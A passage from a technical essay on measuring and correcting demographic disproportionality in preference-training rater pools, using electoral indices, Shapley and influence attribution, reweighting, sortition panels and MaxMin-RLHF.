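The Shapley values are +62.1 points for A, −30.8 for B and −21.3 for C. They sum to +10, the total change from the starting model. C's value is three times as large as the effect measured by retraining, because the Shapley average includes cases where C supplies all the data and fully determines the result. Those cases seem to have little bearing on what C did to the actual model.

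Three groups require seven training runs and ten require 1,023, not counting repeats. The values also depend on how the analyst divides the data. If B and C count as one group, A's value drops from 62.1 to 55. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that, under a common condition, a data owner can raise its expected total by splitting its data among "shell companies". They propose valuing each data point separately and summing the values, and prove that no other method satisfies their five conditions. Their algorithm greatly speeds this up, but the number of evaluations still grows slightly faster than the number of data points, so a preference dataset would require a lot of retraining.

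Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value, which gives every combination of the other data equal weight. It tolerates more noise than any other measure in its family before two data points swap ranks, but the values no longer sum to the total change. With either method, the evaluator must choose what to measure. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) finds that this choice can greatly change what individuals receive, and that a dishonest evaluator could use it to favour particular demographic groups.

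### Why the effects don't make good shares

The electoral indices need shares that sum to 100%, and these effects don't convert into meaningful ones. Dividing the Shapley values by the total change of 10 points would give A 621%, B −308% and C −213%. Influence estimates are even less suitable because they can have no total to divide by. At the exact minimum of an unpenalized loss, all the pulls balance, so the groups' estimates sum to zero, as +24, −18 and −6 do.

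One possible solution is to ignore the signs. The next table does this for the same data and model, with each group's population share equal to its data share.

| Method | A | B | C | Loosemore–Hanby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Retraining without the group | 65% | 28% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Influence functions | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 10.0 |
| Shapley values | 54% | 27% | 19% | 8.6 |

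One method gives C less than its proportional share, and another gives it almost twice that share. The influence shares are especially awkward because the two sides must balance, so each side gets exactly half on any prompt like this one, even if 90% of the raters are on one side.

The estimate also depends on the choice of prompts. C might pull against A on religion and with A on politics, so averaging its signed effects across both could give zero. In the MultiNLI data, people whose examples improved the classifier on one genre of text often made it worse on another. The total change also depends on the starting model, and it can be zero even when the groups pulled hard.

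For these reasons, I don't think a disproportionality index should be the main way to report causal influence. A better measure is how much a group's comparisons raised the frequency of its preferred answer, divided by the group's population share. In the example, retraining without each group gives effects of 60 points for A, 25.7 for B and 6.7 for C, or 1.00, 0.86 and 0.67 points per percentage point of population. These ratios resemble advantage ratios but don't divide up a fixed total. They differ between groups even when the data are proportional, because removing a large group has a disproportionately large effect. A ratio below 1 therefore isn't by itself evidence of unfair treatment.

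### A procedure for reporting influence

A developer with a handful of groups could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, choose the groups and a set of prompts on which they disagree. Record each group's preferred answers, using people who weren't raters.
2. Measure how often the starting model gives each group's preferred answers.
3. Train on all the data, then without each group, then without the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. Repeat every version with several random seeds.
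4. For each group removed, report the change in every group's preferred answers, with its sign and a confidence interval, separately for each topic.
5. Use influence functions to look for smaller groups or individual raters worth testing, and confirm anything important by retraining.

With three groups and five seeds, this takes 35 training runs. If a company can retrain only the reward model, it can estimate the effect on the main model by sampling answers from the starting model and reweighting them with the policy formula. The company should then say that it hasn't tested the final model's behaviour.

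The number of seeds determines which groups' effects are detectable. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing five runs of one version with five of another gives a 95% interval of about 2.9 points either way. With proportional data, C's effect of 6.7 points would be clearly distinguishable from zero. With the original data, where C supplies 3% of the comparisons, its effect is about 2.4 points and the interval includes zero. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 32 runs of each version.

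Small groups are therefore the most likely to lack influence and the hardest to measure. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that C had no influence, and a company shouldn't report that it does. Better statistical methods may reduce the cost; *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), for instance, mentions recent work on confidence intervals for Shapley values. The intervals above cover only the randomness of training. A different sample of raters from C might have preferred different answers, and with five raters, that uncertainty could easily be larger than the uncertainty from training. To include it, the developer would have to resample whole raters, rather than individual comparisons, before each run.

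## Raters who belong to several groups, and where group lines are drawn

So far, every rater has belonged to exactly one of groups A, B and C. Real raters belong to several groups at once, defined by traits such as age, sex, religion and country. A pool of raters can match the population on each trait while badly misrepresenting their combinations. Suppose the population divides evenly into four combinations of age and residence, and a company recruits from only two of them.

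| | Young urban | Young rural | Old urban | Old rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pool share | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Half of the pool is young and half lives in a city, as in the population, so every index is 0 for age and for residence. But across the four combinations of age and residence, the Loosemore–Hanby index is 50, the Gallagher index is 35.4 and the Sainte-Laguë index is 100.

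Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern in automated decisions. Their imaginary classifier approves Black men and white women and rejects everybody else. It approves half of all men, half of all women and half of each race, so checking either attribute alone shows no disparity. They found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making classifiers fairer often succeed on each attribute but fail on combinations of them.

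### When the combinations matter

A pool that has combinations of groups in the wrong proportions can still give the right average preference. The next table shows the percentage of people in each combination who prefer a particular answer, under two assumptions.

| | Young urban | Young rural | Old urban | Old rural | Population | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
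| Young rural people differ | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

In the first row, youth and city life each add 20 points of support, whatever the other attribute is. The pool's surpluses and shortfalls therefore cancel within each age and each place, and the average is correct. In the second row, youth raises support in the city but lowers it in the countryside, and the pool's average is off by 10 points. Balancing each attribute separately is therefore enough to make the pooled preferences accurate if the attributes' effects add up. It doesn't ensure equal treatment, because young rural people have no raters in either case.

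Only data can show whether the effects add up. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images shown with their prompts. The raters were spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. For each group, the team divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

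Raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.04, but the Black raters among them scored 1.39. Black raters of all ages scored 1.12, and Black raters aged 44 and over scored 1.06. Combinations of age and gender showed no significant pattern. A developer who can track only a few combinations would probably do better to track ethnicity with age than gender with age, at least for judgements of harmful images. The evidence is indirect, because a group can also be unusually cohesive when two separate effects shift its members' ratings in the same direction.

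### What merging groups does to a score

Reporting age alone merges young urban people with young rural people, and old urban people with old rural people. The effect is easiest to see in the company's original data shares.

| Grouping | Loosemore–Hanby | Gallagher | Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 17 | 14.80 | 13.05 |
| B and C merged | 17 | 17 | 12.04 |
| A and C merged | 10 | 10 | 4.76 |
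| A and B merged | 7 | 7 | 5.44 |

Merging groups $i$ and $j$ replaces their gaps, $g_i$ and $g_j$, with $g_i+g_j$. Since $|g_i+g_j|$ can't exceed $|g_i|+|g_j|$, merging can't raise the Loosemore–Hanby index. The index stays the same if both groups have too much weight or both have too little, as B and C do, and falls if their gaps have opposite signs.

Merging can't raise the Sainte-Laguë index either. The fall is exactly

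$$\frac{g_i^2}{p_i}+\frac{g_j^2}{p_j}-\frac{(g_i+g_j)^2}{p_i+p_j}=\frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i+p_j}\,(a_i-a_j)^2,$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the groups' advantage ratios. The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two ratios are equal. For B and C it is $7.5 \times (0.667-0.3)^2$, or 1.01, which is the difference between 13.05 and 12.04.

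Merging two groups can raise or lower the Gallagher index, because it changes the index's square by $g_i g_j$, the product of the two groups' gaps. B's gap is −10 and C's is −7, so merging them raises the square by 70, from 219 to 289, and the index to 17.

On Loosemore–Hanby or Sainte-Laguë, a single attribute can therefore never score higher than that attribute combined with others. A pool that scores badly on age alone scores at least as badly on age and residence together, but a pool that scores well on age may still score badly on the combination. On the Gallagher index, a single attribute can score higher than the combination.

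Merging C with A hides C's shortfall by offsetting it against A's surplus, which cuts the Loosemore–Hanby index from 17 to 10. Merging is harmless for the pooled preferences only if the merged groups like the same answers.

### The "other" category

Election results often combine small parties in a row labelled "other", which political scientists have treated differently. According to Electowiki's wiki page *Proportional representation*, Gallagher counted these parties as one category and Lijphart left them out. The disagreement may be smaller than this suggests. The worked example in Gallagher's 1991 article, an election in Luxembourg, includes a row for others, but they had only 0.4% of the vote and barely affected the result. In the same article, Gallagher warned that lumping unrepresented parties together raises his index. Trinity College Dublin's *Indices.xls*, a guide to calculating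 the index, now calls treating them as one party a serious mistake.

The guide's example is the 2020 election in Burkina Faso, where the 104 smallest parties together won 11.53% of the votes and no seats.

| Treatment of the 104 parties | Gallagher index |
|---|---|
| Each counted separately (correct) | 8.16 |
| Left out of the sum | 8.09 |
| Assumed to be half the size of the smallest larger party | 8.22 |
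| Counted as one party | 11.48 |

The merging formulas show that lumping these parties together distorts only the Gallagher index. All 104 parties have negative gaps and an advantage ratio of zero, so merging them changes neither Loosemore–Hanby nor Sainte-Laguë. Leaving them out hardly affects the Gallagher index, but it would lower Loosemore–Hanby by 5.8 points and Sainte-Laguë by 11.5. Anyone who applies the guide's advice to raters should do so only for the Gallagher index.

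A row such as "other ethnicity" is harder to handle than a row of parties that won no seats, because it may combine groups with too many raters and groups with none. *Measures of vote-seat disproportionality for incomplete data* (Bochsler, 2022) used 735 parliamentary elections to test ways of estimating the contents of such rows. The rows substantially affected the disproportionality indices, and several methods based on logical limits on their contents did considerably better than the usual shortcuts.

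One can set such limits for raters too. If "other" covers 8% of the population and 10% of the rater pool, it adds at least 1 point to the Loosemore–Hanby index. It adds almost 9 points if all its raters come from one tiny group and the rest of the groups in "other" have none.

### Hanretty's voters with two votes

A Scottish voter can support two parties at once, much as a rater can belong to several groups, because each voter has one vote for a constituency member and another for a party list. Researchers usually calculate disproportionality from the list votes alone. In 2021, many supporters of the Scottish National Party (SNP) gave their list votes to the Greens, so this method understates the SNP's support and exaggerates its advantage in seats.

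Hanretty therefore extends the Sainte-Laguë index from parties to types of voter. A voter's type is the party or parties they voted for, regardless of which vote went to which party. The calculation for someone who voted for the SNP and the Greens has four steps.

1. Divide each party's share of the seats by the proportion of voters who supported it with either vote. The SNP's ratio is 49.6 / 49.9, or 0.994, and the Greens' is 6.2 / 8.8, or 0.705.
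2. Average the two ratios, which gives 0.85.
3. Divide by the average across all voters. Here it is 0.827 instead of 1, because people who split their votes count towards two parties. The result is 1.03.
4. Subtract 1, square the difference and multiply by the type's share of voters, 6.7%. Adding up these figures for all types gives the index.

A person who gave both votes to the SNP has a ratio of 1.20, and a person who gave both to the Greens has a ratio of 0.85. The extended index for the election is 5.3%, compared with 6.9% from list votes alone. If nobody had split their votes, the extended index would equal the ordinary index.

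Election results don't show how people combined their votes, so Hanretty took the combinations from a survey and weighted it to match the official totals. Adding separate indices for the two ballots would not have worked, because the indices have no sign and can't show when one ballot makes up for the other.

### Averaging a rater's advantages

The same idea can be adapted to raters by giving each person in the target population the average of their groups' advantage ratios. With $K$ attributes, the index becomes

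$$\sum_t p_t\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{k,t}-1\Big)^2,$$

where $t$ is a combination of attributes, $p_t$ its population share, and $a_{k,t}$ the advantage ratio of its group on attribute $k$. Hanretty's third step drops out. Everybody belongs to exactly one group per attribute, so the ratios already average 1.

Suppose half the population are women and half live in the countryside. Suppose also that women and rural people each have a ratio of 0.6, and men and city people each have a ratio of 1.4. The Sainte-Laguë index is 16 for either attribute alone. If women are as likely as men to live in the countryside, the extended index is 8, because many people's advantage on one attribute offsets a disadvantage on the other. If all the women live in the countryside and all the men in the city, the extended index is 16.

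The extended index thus captures disadvantages that fall on the same people. The analyst needs figures on combinations of attributes only for the population, and a census may supply them. The company can publish figures on each of its raters' attributes separately.

However, the adaptation assumes that young urban and old rural raters can together represent a young rural person. This is reasonable if the attributes' effects are additive. If they aren't, the index can fail to detect the problem at all, as with the pool that opened this section, for which it is 0. The adapted index never exceeds the ordinary Sainte-Laguë index computed across combinations of attributes.

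The equal weights are another weakness. Hanretty also weights the two votes equally and acknowledges that other weights are possible. For raters, equal weights let a company improve a bad score by adding an attribute on which its data happen to match the population. If A, B and C were religions and the data also matched the population perfectly by sex, the index for the company's data shares would drop from 13.05 to 3.26, even though the same raters had made the same comparisons. Weighting each attribute by how well it predicts preferences would be better, but those weights would also need evidence to support them.

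### Three dimensions in Chile

Chile's constitutional convention of 2021 had to balance districts, lists of candidates, and women and men. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems*, measure all three at once. They start from the votes $V_{d\ell g}$ for candidates of gender $g$ on list $\ell$ in district $d$, and calculate a fair share of the seats for each combination:

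$$f_{d\ell g}=V_{d\ell g}\,\lambda_d\,\lambda_\ell\,\lambda_g.$$

The three multipliers scale the votes so that each district gets its legal number of seats, each list gets the seats it is due from its national vote, and each gender gets half. Only one table of fair shares satisfies all these totals. The three-dimensional Gallagher index then applies the usual formula to the gaps between actual seats and fair shares for every combination of district, list and gender.

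Cembrano and colleagues compared four alternatives with the method Chile used to allocate the 138 seats not reserved for ethnic minorities. Chile's method allocated seats to lists district by district, while the alternatives start from each list's national vote.

| Gallagher index | Method used | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lists, nationally | 4.6% | 1.3–3.8% |
| Lists, average within districts | 14.5% | 18.2–19.0% |
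| District, list and gender together | 3.9% | 3.6–3.8% |

Nationally, the sixth most popular list won almost 4% of the vote and no seats, but it would have won five under any of the alternatives. The three-dimensional index hardly differs between the methods. Cembrano and colleagues explain that the alternatives improve the national result but worsen the local ones, so the two changes roughly offset each other.

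Rounding is probably another reason. With 28 districts, 22 lists and two genders, there are 1,232 possible combinations for 138 seats. If every seat went to a different combination and missed its fair share by half a seat, the index would be 3.0% from rounding alone. With so many combinations, the index mostly reflects the fact that seats can't be divided. Adding attributes to a joint index for raters would cause the same problem.

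The scaling formula is useful when a census publishes only separate totals for age, religion and so on. An analyst can take the counts for each combination of groups from a survey, scale them to match the census totals, and use the result as the population shares.

### Combinations with hardly anyone in them

The seven attributes that Sana and colleagues use would produce 2,187 combinations even if each had only three categories. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which destroys the statistical power that broad groups provide. If 100 raters were chosen at random from a population with 30 equally common combinations, chance alone would produce a Loosemore–Hanby index of about 22 and a Sainte-Laguë index of about 29.

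Kearns and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that the data needed to estimate a figure for every combination of attributes to within a fixed error grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. The two claims can both be true, because an error of one percentage point is small for a group with 30% of the population but as large as the whole share of a group with 1%. It is therefore feasible to estimate gaps in percentage points for many groups at once, but not advantage ratios.

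For elections, Trinity College Dublin's *Election indices* recommends listing every party above 0.1% of the vote separately, and certainly every party above 0.5%. These thresholds are too low for most rater pools. A common rule for chi-squared tests is to expect at least five people in each category, so a group needs to make up at least 5% of the population if there are 100 raters, or 0.5% if there are 1,000.

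With a few hundred raters or more, an analyst can also search for skewed combinations of attributes automatically. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to a standard learning problem, so ordinary machine-learning tools can often do it. An analyst could adapt this by mixing the raters' records with equally many from a population survey and training a classifier to predict from the attributes which source each record came from. If the classifier is right about a fraction $c$ of new records, the Loosemore–Hanby index across combinations is at least $2c-1$, apart from sampling error. For the pool of young urban and old rural people, a classifier could reach 75% accuracy, which gives the index's true value of 50%.

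The search has to be limited to groups that can be described in advance. Otherwise it could pick out the people the company didn't hire, whose advantage ratio is always zero. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong.

### Raters who decline to say

Some raters withhold an attribute. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), one of the 1,500 participants declined to give an age, and 86 (5.7%) declined to answer the most-skipped question. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 participants, the highest rate was 4.0%. These low rates add up across attributes. If 3% of raters withheld each of seven attributes independently, 19% would be missing at least one and could not be placed in a full table of combinations.

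The effect depends on which raters decline to state their group. Suppose 66 of the company's 100 raters say they belong to A, 24 to B and 4 to C, and the other 6 decline.

| Treatment of the six | Loosemore–Hanby for pool shares | C's advantage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10.2 | 0.43 |
| Assume all belong to A | 12 | 0.40 |
| Assume all belong to C | 6 | 1.00 |
| Count them as a separate group | 12 | 0.40 |

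Leaving out the six raters assumes that they resemble everyone else, which is doubtful if members of a small or unpopular group have more reason to keep quiet. C could have anything from 40% of its proportional share to all of it, and no formula can narrow that range without more information. Counting the six as a separate group with no population share gives an upper limit for the Loosemore–Hanby index, because moving them into their real groups is a form of merging and can't raise the index. This doesn't work for the Sainte-Laguë index, which would divide by that group's population share of zero.

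### What to report

A developer should choose the groups before looking at the shares, preferably using the census's own categories, and publish the number of raters and comparisons in each. Outsiders can then merge groups themselves, but they can't split groups the developer has merged. Where privacy or small numbers require merging, the developer should combine groups with similar preferences and say which groups it combined.

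Loosemore–Hanby is the best index for the main figures because merging groups affects it predictably. The developer should report it for each attribute and for one or two pairs of attributes likely to interact, along with the value expected by chance. If age and ethnicity score 4 and 6 separately but 25 together, and chance would account for only 8 of the 25, the next round of recruitment should set targets for combinations of the two. Each figure also needs a range that allows for raters who declined to answer. The Gallagher index is safe for comparing pools only when both are divided into the same groups.

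## Rebalancing with panels and weights

A developer with a skewed rater pool can partly correct this without hiring more raters by changing how much each comparison counts in the training loss. Per-rater normalization divides each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made, so that every rater has the same total weight. Group weighting multiplies each rater's weight by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The table applies both corrections to the example company, with weights scaled to average 1.

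| Group | Comparisons per rater | Weight to equalize raters | Weight to match the population | Combined weight per comparison | Data share after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 60% |
| B | 80 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 30% |
| C | 60 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 10% |

The first correction alone makes the data shares equal the pool shares. After both corrections, every disproportionality index for data shares is zero, and a comparison from group C counts about four times as much as one from group A. A developer could skip the first correction and get the same group totals by weighting comparisons by group, but the busiest raters would then dominate each group's total.

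### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people, so it can lower the effective number of raters. When the weights sum to 1, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, the formula in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020).

Suppose there are $n$ raters, and group $i$ has pool share $q_i$ and population share $p_i$. The group has $nq_i$ raters, and each has a weight of $p_i/(nq_i)$ after both corrections. The effective number of raters is then

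$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i nq_i\left(\frac{p_i}{nq_i}\right)^2}=\frac{n}{\sum_i p_i^2/q_i}=\frac{n}{1+\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2/q_i}.$$

The last sum is the Sainte-Laguë index with pool share instead of population share in the denominator. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) uses the same formula for importance sampling, which estimates averages in one distribution from samples of another. Reweighting a rater pool is a form of importance sampling.

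In the example, the sum $\sum_i p_i^2/q_i$ is 0.514 + 0.360 + 0.200, or 1.074, so the 100 weighted raters have an effective sample size of about 93. The company's original data, with their unequal workloads, had an effective sample size of 97.6. The correction reduces it only slightly because the pool was moderately skewed.

The formula assumes that raters are equally noisy. Survey statisticians use an equivalent formula by Leslie Kish, in which the proportional increase in variance equals the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, point out that Kish's formula is a good approximation when the groups differ little in their answers, but does not account for the bias that weighting is meant to remove.

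Weighting makes the pooled preferences more accurate only if the groups disagree enough. Suppose A's members are $d$ percentage points more likely than everyone else to prefer some answer. If A's share of the pool is 10 points too high, the pool overstates that answer's support by $d/10$ points. Weighting removes this error but raises the sampling variance by 7.4%. With opinion close to evenly divided, the two effects cancel when $d$ is about 14 points for 100 raters, or about 4 points for 1,000. A company with a small pool may therefore get slightly worse estimates by correcting for groups that mostly agree, though it might still make the correction to treat their members equally.

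Per-rater normalization has a separate drawback, and how much it matters depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose again that 20 raters made 80% of the comparisons, this time in a dataset the size of HH, with 115 raters and 169,352 comparisons. Normalization raises the effective number of raters from about 31 to 115, but lowers the effective number of comparisons from 169,352 to about 49,000. This is worthwhile if raters have stable tastes that differ from person to person, but not if they all want the same thing and make random mistakes. Normalization also puts a rater's entire weight on a single comparison if that's all they made, so a developer may want to cap the weights.

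Weighting cannot restore the influence of a group without raters, because any weight multiplied by zero comparisons is zero. If C had one rater instead of five, and B had 29, the effective number of raters after weighting would fall to 55, and that one person would have 10% of the training weight. If C had none, the formula for the effective number of raters would divide by zero, and the Loosemore–Hanby index could not fall below 10 unless the company recruited raters from C, however it weighted A and B.

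### Choosing a panel by lottery

Instead of weighting, a company can train on a smaller panel that matches the population. In the example, it could keep all five raters from C and draw 15 of the 25 from B and 30 of the 70 from A. This gives an exactly proportional panel of 50 but discards half the pool, whereas weighting loses the equivalent of seven raters.

Drawing such a panel is easy for one attribute but hard for seven at once. Organizers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public deliberate on policy, have the same problem. They invite thousands of people at random, and the pool of volunteers usually has too many graduates. They then draw a panel from the pool by lot (sortition), subject to quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. People from groups that are scarce in the pool have to be picked more often to meet the quotas, so volunteers can't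 all have the same chance of selection.

An older selection algorithm filled the panel one person at a time and did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested it on data from ten real assemblies and found that in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, randomly draws one panel from a set that meets the quotas. It sets the probability of each panel to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older algorithm and 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

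Sana and colleagues applied LEXIMIN to PRISM, with US adults as the target population. They set quotas for each of their seven attributes separately, not for combinations of attributes. Each category could deviate by up to a tenth of its target, except "other" and "prefer not to say", which had no limits. The largest panel that could satisfy the quotas had 145 raters.

They used the lottery in two ways. *Hard Panel* draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. *Soft Panel* trains on the whole pool and weights each rater by $\pi_i$, their chance of selection. Both include per-rater normalization. If $L_i$ is rater $i$'s average loss and $k$ is the panel size, the objective for a panel $S$ is

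$$L_{\text{hard}}(S)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i .$$

Rater $i$ appears in the sum with probability $\pi_i$, so averaging over the lottery gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{hard}}(S)\big]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}=L_{\text{soft}}.$$

The middle step works because every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the chances sum to $k$. In the running example, the chances for the panel of 50 would be 0.43 for A, 0.60 for B and 1 for C, proportional to the group weights in the first table.

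Soft Panel also always has at least as many effective raters as Hard Panel. Its effective number is $k^2/\sum_i\pi_i^2$. Each chance $\pi_i$ is at most 1, so $\sum_i\pi_i^2$ is at most $\sum_i\pi_i = k$, and the effective number is at least $k$. Statistically, one would therefore expect Soft Panel to do at least as well as Hard Panel.

### The experiment

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models of three sizes, starting from versions without instruction training. They compared the models trained with the two panels against the model before DPO, a model trained in the ordinary way on the full pool, and a model trained on US-Rep, a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US. PRISM's raters scored several answers per turn, and the team turned every difference in scores, however small, into a pair with a preferred and a rejected answer.

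The test used a "constitution" of 75 rules that an earlier project compiled from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 US adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, and the five models answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst, five times, with the order shuffled. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The points are Borda scores, which give a model one point for each model ranked below it, so the average can range from 0 to 4.

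| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Average uses of each pair | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the full-pool model, Hard Panel won 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2 to 63.4%) and Soft Panel won 52.0% (95% interval 50.6 to 53.4%). The five ranked in the same order for the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

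### Why the panel won

Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing demographic representativeness brings a model closer to the values of a representative public. The Soft Panel result modestly supports that conclusion. Its baseline lacked both per-rater normalization and demographic weights, so either could explain the two-point advantage over an even split. But PRISM's raters had fairly even workloads, so the demographic weights probably account for most of it.

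Hard Panel's much larger gain is poor evidence for the same conclusion, because its objective is, on average, identical to Soft Panel's. Soft Panel scored 0.08 points higher than the full pool, and Hard Panel scored 0.45 points higher than Soft Panel. If representativeness explained the second gain, Soft Panel should have had it too.

Only the objectives are equal, not the trained models, which makes Hard Panel's win more puzzling. A fully trained Soft Panel model has, by definition, the lowest possible loss on the representative average of PRISM's raters, so no Hard Panel model can beat it on that measure. Hard Panel must therefore have won either because Soft Panel was not fully trained or because the test measures something other than agreement with PRISM's raters as a representative group.

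The team drew only one panel, so one possible explanation is that its 145 members happen to have tastes that suit the constitution. The intervals reflect variation in the test questions and the judge's rankings, and would be just as narrow if this panel were unusual. Repeating the experiment with three model sizes doesn't rule out chance if all three learned from the same panel.

Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 updates, which is two passes over the full pool but about 20 over the Hard Panel's pairs. A model learns pairs far more thoroughly when it sees them 20 times instead of twice. Since these models had no previous training as assistants, the Hard Panel model may also have picked up more of the general habits of a good chatbot, which GPT-5.2 would reward under almost any rule. US-Rep fits this pattern, since it was the second-smallest dataset and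 finished second.

Training on the smaller datasets changed the models' parameters more, by 0.275% of their overall size for Hard Panel and 0.291% for US-Rep, compared with 0.240% for the full pool. Retraining the Hard Panel model for 2,200 steps and the US-Rep model for 2,100 reduced these changes to about 0.24%. The ranking stayed the same, and Hard Panel's score dropped only from 2.46 to 2.44.

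This check makes it unlikely that Hard Panel won only because it moved further from the starting model. But 2,200 steps is still about 12 passes over its pairs, compared with two for Soft Panel, and two models can move the same distance in very different directions. A more direct test would train on several panels from the LEXIMIN lottery and several panels of 145 randomly chosen raters, all for the same number of steps. If the random panels did as well, demographic balance would explain little of the result.

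Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US, with 27 in the UK and the rest elsewhere. The quotas matched the proportions of American ethnic and religious groups, but people living abroad could fill them. Every category with a quota was within 4.4 percentage points of its target, but grouped by country, the panel has a Loosemore–Hanby index of 61, because 61% of its members come from outside the target population. The panel still beat US-Rep 57.6% of the time on rules written by Americans. Either country matters less than the seven attributes, or the constitution test isn't very sensitive to whom the raters represent.

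Two details of the training may have kept Soft Panel close to the full-pool model. First, the team divided the weighted loss in each batch by the batch's total weight. In a batch of one pair, the weight would cancel out completely. The published figures imply batches of about 33 pairs, in which a pair that should count ten times as much as the others counts only about eight times as much. Second, at the KL strength of 0.1, demographic weights have a visible effect mainly on prompts where the raters are almost evenly split.

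*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the later conference version of the paper, tests other panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second dataset, and describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". Hard Panel is still best on PRISM, but Soft Panel is more competitive when filtering discards a lot of higher-quality data. For a company choosing between the two, weighting seems the better default because it keeps every rater's comparisons and doesn't depend on a single panel draw.

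### Protecting the worst-off group

Correcting data shares leaves small groups small. Some methods ignore population share altogether and try to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$ and choose the policy by

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

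At each training step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and updates the policy to raise that score. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because the method can infer the groups from the raters' choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. In a test with simulated raters, it assigned every rater to the correct group by the fourth round.

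Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on preferences from two groups of raters with different tastes, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted their preferences with 67 and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of 2 to 1, its accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, about the same as chance, and at 10 to 1 it was 42%. Most of the drop had therefore already occurred when the smaller group was still a third of the raters.

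They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, on the preferences of three pairs of groups. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's answers that GPT-4 rated above the original model's when judging by each group's preferences. Group 2 is the minority in the last column.

| Test | Group | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
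| | 2 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second pair | 1 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| | 2 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Third pair | 1 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| | 2 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin was better for both groups in every test, and its advantage over the 10-to-1 model was 10 to 15 points for the minority. However, its reward models seem to have come from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, its advantage for group 2 was 8, 2 and 3 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

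The reward model for a very small group also has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) keeps the MaxMin objective but lets groups share part of the reward model. A shared layer learns general traits of answers, such as brevity or correctness, from everyone's comparisons, and each group has its own small set of weights on those traits. Under the paper's assumptions, the error in a group's reward model shrinks as the whole dataset grows, while under MaxMin it shrinks only as the group's own data grows.

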